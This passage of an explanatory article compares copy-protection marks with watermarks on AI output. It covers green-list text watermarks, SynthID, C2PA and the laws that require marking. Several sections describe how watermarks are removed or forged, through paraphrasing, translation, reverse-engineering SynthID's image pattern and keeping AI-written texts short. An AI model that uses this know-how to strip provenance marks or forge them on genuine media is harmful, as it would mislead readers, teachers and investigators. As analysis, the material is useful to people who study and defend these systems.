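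A prosecution can expose a mark in the same way, because the owner may have to disclose in court how the mark works and the key for reading it. *Copyright and DRM* therefore suggests using several keys, so that disclosing one does not give away the rest.

Forensic marks were less useful for products with millions of buyers. Apple marked the songs it sold so that record companies could trace shared copies to the customer, but Amazon did not mark its downloads. Some people believed marks reduced sales, since honest buyers had reason to worry about the consequences if someone else shared their songs.

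In live sport, the owner has to find the pirate's account before the match ends. Giving each viewer a separate mark can delay the stream, and subscribers don't want to hear their neighbours cheer before they see the goal. Anderson thinks these delays may have done more than any attack to end the use of copyright marks, because they encouraged companies to recognise the match itself instead.

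## Do watermarks on AI outputs face the same attackers?

AI developers use both public and private watermark detectors, as the owners of films and pictures did. Anyone can check a picture for Google's watermark, but Anthropic lets only approved organisations check text for Claude's. But most people with a reason to evade these watermarks are not pirates. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own needs only one unmarked essay, and she can often get it without removing a watermark.

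### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed using these choices to leave a statistical trace. Before the model picks each token, the software randomly divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division depends on the preceding tokens, so the lists change at every step (*Improving the Generation Quality of Watermarked Large Language Models*, 2023). Someone with the secret key can reconstruct them later. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler version that uses one green list throughout, which serves as the key.

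The software favours green tokens by adding a number, δ, to their scores, which multiplies their odds against the red ones by *e*^δ. If δ is 2, a green token that was as likely as its only red alternative is now chosen 88% of the time. A green token that had a 1% chance rises to only 7%, so the watermark seldom makes the model choose an unsuitable word. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a larger δ makes the mark harder to remove but the writing worse.

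To check a text, the detector counts its green tokens. Call this number *G*, the total number of tokens *T*, and the green share of the vocabulary γ. A text written without the key should contain about γ*T* green tokens, give or take a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). The detector works out how many standard deviations *G* is above the expected number:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*)/√(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and γ is 0.5. Without a watermark, it should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If it contains 130, *z* is 30/7.1, or about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. If someone rewrites the text and only 110 green tokens remain, *z* falls to 1.4. Roughly one unmarked text in twelve would score that high, so a teacher could not fairly accuse anyone on that evidence.

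Length matters a great deal because *z* grows with the square root of *T*. The table applies the same green shares, 65% before rewriting and 55% after, to texts of different lengths.

| Tokens | *z* before rewriting | *z* after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The rewriting hides the watermark in a paragraph but leaves it easy to detect in a long essay. A cheat who edits lightly is therefore much more likely to avoid detection with a short answer.

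*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that real detectors raise more false alarms than the theory allows. One likely cause is that people repeat phrases. A repeated phrase gets the same score each time, so the tokens are not independent evidence.

The designer also has to decide how many preceding tokens determine the green list. If four do, changing one word disturbs its own score and those of the next four. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that using fewer makes the mark harder to remove, and that a single fixed list, which uses none, survives unless someone changes most of the text. But a fixed list is also the easiest to forge, because the model always favours the same words and an outsider who collects enough of its writing can work out which ones they are.

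### How SynthID marks text and images

Google DeepMind calls its watermarks SynthID. The text version, published in *Nature* in October 2024, can leave each word's overall probability unchanged. The software draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities and gives each a score that looks random but depends on a key and the preceding words. The higher-scoring word wins each match in a knockout tournament, and the final winner goes into the text.

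Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 90% chance and "grey" 10%, and two candidates drawn with those chances meet in a single match. Both candidates are "overcast" 81% of the time, and there is one of each 18% of the time. In those mixed matches each word is equally likely to have the higher score, so "overcast" wins half of them. It therefore wins 81% + 9% = 90% of the time, the same as its chance without a watermark.

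The winners still score above chance on average. If every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, unmarked text averages 0.5. The winner of a mixed match averages 0.75, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. The overall average is 0.545 in this example and would be 0.625 if the two words were equally likely. If only one word will do, there are no mixed matches and the average stays at 0.5. Computer code and factual statements leave less choice of words than stories do, so they carry weaker marks.

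Google tested its text watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). Claude uses a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved in a text, and that the watermark contains no information about the user.

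For images, SynthID uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to the finished picture and another to detect it. The version Google offers partners also hides a 136-bit message, which can distinguish one customer from another. The detector can recognise the mark even when damage has made the message unreadable. Google leaves some pictures unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, because the pattern would be visible.

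Google DeepMind tested the partner version against 30 kinds of alteration, including cropping, compression and noise. When set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake, the detector found 99.72% of the marks, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. When Google combined several alterations at full strength, the detector found 98.06% and the next best method found 55.96%. Most of these alterations happen to pictures as people share them, so the results show that marks survive ordinary handling, but not that they survive someone who studies the watermark to remove it.

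Even a 0.1% error rate is too high for checking the whole internet. At that rate, a service that scanned a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them, so Google uses very strict settings.

Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 and 180 billion by October, an increase of more than half a billion a day, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that anyone can use for images, video and audio. It also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google bars bulk queries (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026), which makes it harder for attackers to test thousands of altered pictures against the detector.

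Text marks are less widespread. In August, OpenAI was mainly marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic has since added text marks to all the Claude models listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, although the marks may be unreliable in six older models when a programmer changes certain settings.

### Signed metadata

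Many companies also attach to each file a signed record of its origin. The common standard, C2PA, uses digital signatures like those on console games. The software that makes a picture signs the record together with a hash of the file, and anyone can check the signature. Some cameras sign their photographs in the same way.

A C2PA record can contain much more information than a watermark and is much harder to forge, but it is very easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites delete such data from uploads. Nobody can then tell the file from one that never had a record. Watermarks survive screenshots, so developers increasingly use both.

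### Can any watermark last?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can withstand a patient attacker under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of them can turn any good answer into any other.

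The proof starts from the need to avoid false accusations. A person might have written any of the many good essays on a topic, so a fair detector has to treat nearly all of them as unmarked. An attacker who keeps changing a marked essay, and rejects any change that lowers its quality, eventually reaches an essay that has no connection with the secret key. The detector will flag that essay only as often as it flags human writing. If that is 0.1% of the time, the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time without knowing the key or even the type of watermark.

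The final essay can differ in meaning from the first, because the attacker only needs it to get the same grade. Neither the attack nor the watermark is possible when a question has just one acceptable answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks, using Meta's Llama 2. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version with a fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third method. GPT-4 then compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, which is only a slight preference for the originals.

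*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) found the attack much less effective. Across seven ways of editing and three watermarks, it removed the mark from 26% of texts on average. The rate dropped to about 10% when counting only texts that people judged to be as good as the originals. The attack worked best against a watermark called SIR, removing 75% of the marks, or 49% after the quality check.

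Both of Zhang's assumptions had problems in practice. The best AI judge of quality was right only about 77% of the time, so damage to the text built up over many edits. The edited texts also remained traceable, and in all 4,555 tests AI models could tell which of two originals a text had come from, even after as many as a thousand changes. The attack could also be slow, as one method took 213 seconds per step and would need almost six hours for its full 100 steps.

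These are good reasons to doubt that removal was easy in 2025, but they don't show that watermarks are hard to remove in general. A text can lose its mark long before it loses every trace of its origin, and three-quarters of the SIR texts did so under the most successful attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues also counted a mark as removed only when its score fell to within two standard deviations of the average unmarked text. A detector that must avoid false accusations would miss many texts with higher scores, so the attack would probably work more than 26% of the time in practice.

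The models in both experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the quality judges have probably improved most since then. Harel-Canada and colleagues accepted that better judges could make the attack practical, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that removing watermarks would get easier as models improved.

### Tests of removal and forgery

Attackers who exploit a particular scheme's weaknesses can do better than this general method. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that they could learn enough about several text watermarks to remove or forge them, with an average success rate above 80%. They said the attack cost less than $50, a tiny fraction of what pirates paid to have Sky's smartcard reverse engineered. Research in 2025 also found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, substantially weakened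 SynthID's text watermark.

Image watermarks that survive cropping can still fail against deliberate attacks. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested UnMarker, a removal tool that needs no access to a watermark detector. It left even the most resistant watermark they tested detectable in only 43% of images.

In March 2026 an independent programmer, Alosh Denny, published an analysis of about 123,000 images from Gemini. Denny found that the SynthID watermark had regular features that stayed the same from image to image, and reported reducing that regularity by 91%. The change was too small to see, typically about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255. Denny also argued that someone could use the same features to add the watermark to a genuine photograph.

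PPC Land notes that nobody has independently repeated this work and that Google has not published a response. The 91% figure measures how regular the pattern is, so it does not show how often Google's detector would fail. If Denny is right, Google can retrain the detector to recognise damaged marks, but it cannot replace the marks on billions of pictures already published. Film studios had the same difficulty with discs they had already sold.

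### Why remove a mark at all?

The earlier inequality, *n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*, describes an attack that one person develops and many people use. Removing the watermark from one essay doesn't help the next person with theirs, but the inequality applies again if someone shares a removal tool. People can also evade a watermark by switching to a model that doesn't add one. A student who needs an essay on the French Revolution will accept one from any competent model. Film piracy has no equivalent, because people who want a particular film won't accept a different one.

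Evading a watermark is worthwhile when an unmarked text is worth more than it costs to remove the mark or get an equally useful unmarked text elsewhere, whichever is cheaper. A developer can make removal more expensive by improving its watermark, but it can't control the cost of the alternative. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a 1,500-token essay from an open-weight model costs 0.3 cents. Harel-Canada and colleagues accordingly treat removal as a real problem only when the attacker's own model is much weaker than the marked one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and school essays rarely require the latest model.

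Developers of open-weight models can add watermarks too, but they can't make users keep them. Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that people who download a model can more easily disable its safety controls. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with watermarking code that a user could switch off by deleting one line. A developer can instead train the mark into the weights, but someone who has the weights can train them further until the mark fades.

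Most users make things like birthday cards or meeting summaries and don't care whether a detector can recognise them. Others want to deceive but don't know that the mark exists. These people resemble the casual copiers whom Felten distinguished from file sharers, and even a removable mark usually works for them.

Some ordinary users may gain a motive to remove watermarks as labels become more visible. YouTube automatically labels videos when it finds a SynthID mark or a C2PA record, and the uploader can't change the label. PPC Land cites New York University business school research that found labelling advertisements as AI-made cut the share of people who clicked by 31.5%. At that rate, an advertiser that expected 10,000 clicks would lose 3,150, which are worth far more than an unmarked picture costs. But advertisers are easy to find and have reputations to protect.

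### Putting a mark where it doesn't belong

Pirates forged pay-TV cards to watch channels without paying, whereas someone who forges an AI watermark wants to make people disbelieve something true. Suppose a journalist publishes a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe. If the minister's supporters add an AI watermark to a copy and circulate it, a trusted detector will flag that copy as AI-generated.

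States had little reason to attack copy protection, but Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, expected them to try to forge their enemies' watermarks, much as they try to break their enemies' codes. A single successful forgery could achieve a state's aim, and the forger gains more as the public trusts the detector more.

A forger may not need to break the watermark, because AI services also mark genuine material that they have only edited or translated. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full mark even if a person wrote the original. Anthropic therefore warns that a mark is not conclusive evidence of where content came from.

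Light proofreading is less of a problem than some critics fear. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark flags text Claude only proofread. But suppose Claude changes ten words in a 1,000-word article. Under the green-list scheme, even if all ten new words are green, the expected number of green words rises from 500 to about 505, and *z* is 0.3. The detector would not flag the article unless Claude had rewritten much more of it.

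C2PA offers some defence against forged watermarks. If the journalist's camera signed the original recording, the signature shows that the marked version came later. This helps only if the journalist kept the original file and the public looks at the signature as well as the watermark.

### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require developers to mark AI-generated content, and two of them began in August 2026.

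| Place | In force | What developers must mark |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | text, images, audio and video |
| California | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January | images, audio and video |
| China | 1 September 2025 | text, images, audio and video |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of generative systems to mark outputs so that a machine can recognise them as artificial. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, introduced a later date for this requirement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

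A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Under the code, images, audio and video should carry at least two kinds of mark, and free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) should carry a watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that marking harms the quality of only very short texts (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026).

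About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, and the European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

The code treats text detectors more cautiously than image detectors. According to the law firm PLMJ, it restricts less reliable tools, including those for watermarks in free-form text, to specialists. This restriction protects people from false accusations and gives attackers less feedback, but it prevents most teachers and readers from checking a text themselves. Each company's detector recognises only certain marks. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together.

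A mark that software can read is separate from a label that people can see. Companies that use AI must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the text needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. As Stan points out, a newspaper can therefore publish an entirely AI-written article without telling its readers.

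The rules also have a gap for open-weight models. Article 50 covers free systems as well as paid ones, but the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the article does not directly bind companies that provide only a model. The duty applies to whoever turns the model into a system and offers it to others. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home for private purposes has no such duty.

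California's SB 942 requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden information about origin in images, video and sound recordings, and to offer a free tool for checking it. The law does not cover text. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment aimed at open-weight models will bar download sites from knowingly supplying generative systems that leave out the required marks. Californians can still download such systems from sites abroad, and the rule doesn't remove the copies people already have.

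China requires visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata, and it encourages watermarks. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users when they find them. China also bans maliciously removing or forging labels, and supplying tools to do so. Of the three sets of rules, China's are therefore the closest to the American ban on tools for breaking copy protection. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it and keep a record for at least six months. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, but these rules largely don't reach people who run them abroad.

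### Are imperfect marks worth having?

Gleichauf and Geer, senior fellows at the American technology investor In-Q-Tel, advised governments not to commit to watermarks yet. They argued that nobody had clearly defined which threats the marks were supposed to stop. Attackers could use a detector to check whether their changes had worked, and open-source developers and hostile states could decline to add marks. They also worried that a detector would give no warning when someone had learned to remove or forge its mark. They thought a test that sometimes fails might be tolerable in schools but not in most national security work.

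One of their arguments applies poorly to current text watermarks. They assumed that watermarks depend on a secret algorithm, and that exposing it would therefore discredit every mark ever made. Google has published the algorithm for SynthID's text watermark and keeps only the keys secret. A developer can replace a leaked key for new texts, although anyone with the old key could still forge older ones. Their point about unmarked models is much stronger, and improving the watermark would not address it.

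Supporters of watermarking can accept nearly all of this. Zhang and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks, which they proved impossible, from weak ones, which resist only certain changes. They say weak watermarks can help developers keep AI-generated material out of training data and can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or less convenient. Weak watermarks will not stop a determined attacker, but many people who misuse AI won't try hard to remove them.

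An investigator can also learn something from a negative result. Suppose half of the suspicious pictures that a newspaper receives are AI-made, and 60% of those have a mark that the detector can read. Out of 200 pictures, the detector flags 60 of the 100 AI-made ones, leaving 40 AI-made and 100 genuine pictures unflagged, ignoring rare false alarms. The chance that an unflagged picture is AI-made is 40 in 140, or 29%, down from 50%. But if the pictures come from a propaganda agency that always uses an unmarked model, the chance stays at 50%, and a reporter who trusted the negative result would be worse off than if they had not run the test.

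A watermark therefore helps more when the harm comes from many outputs than when a single output is enough to cause it. If thousands of students submit AI-written homework, or websites fill with machine-made articles, catching the careless majority removes much of the problem. A faked video released the night before an election is more like a film on a file-sharing network, because one unmarked copy can reach everyone.
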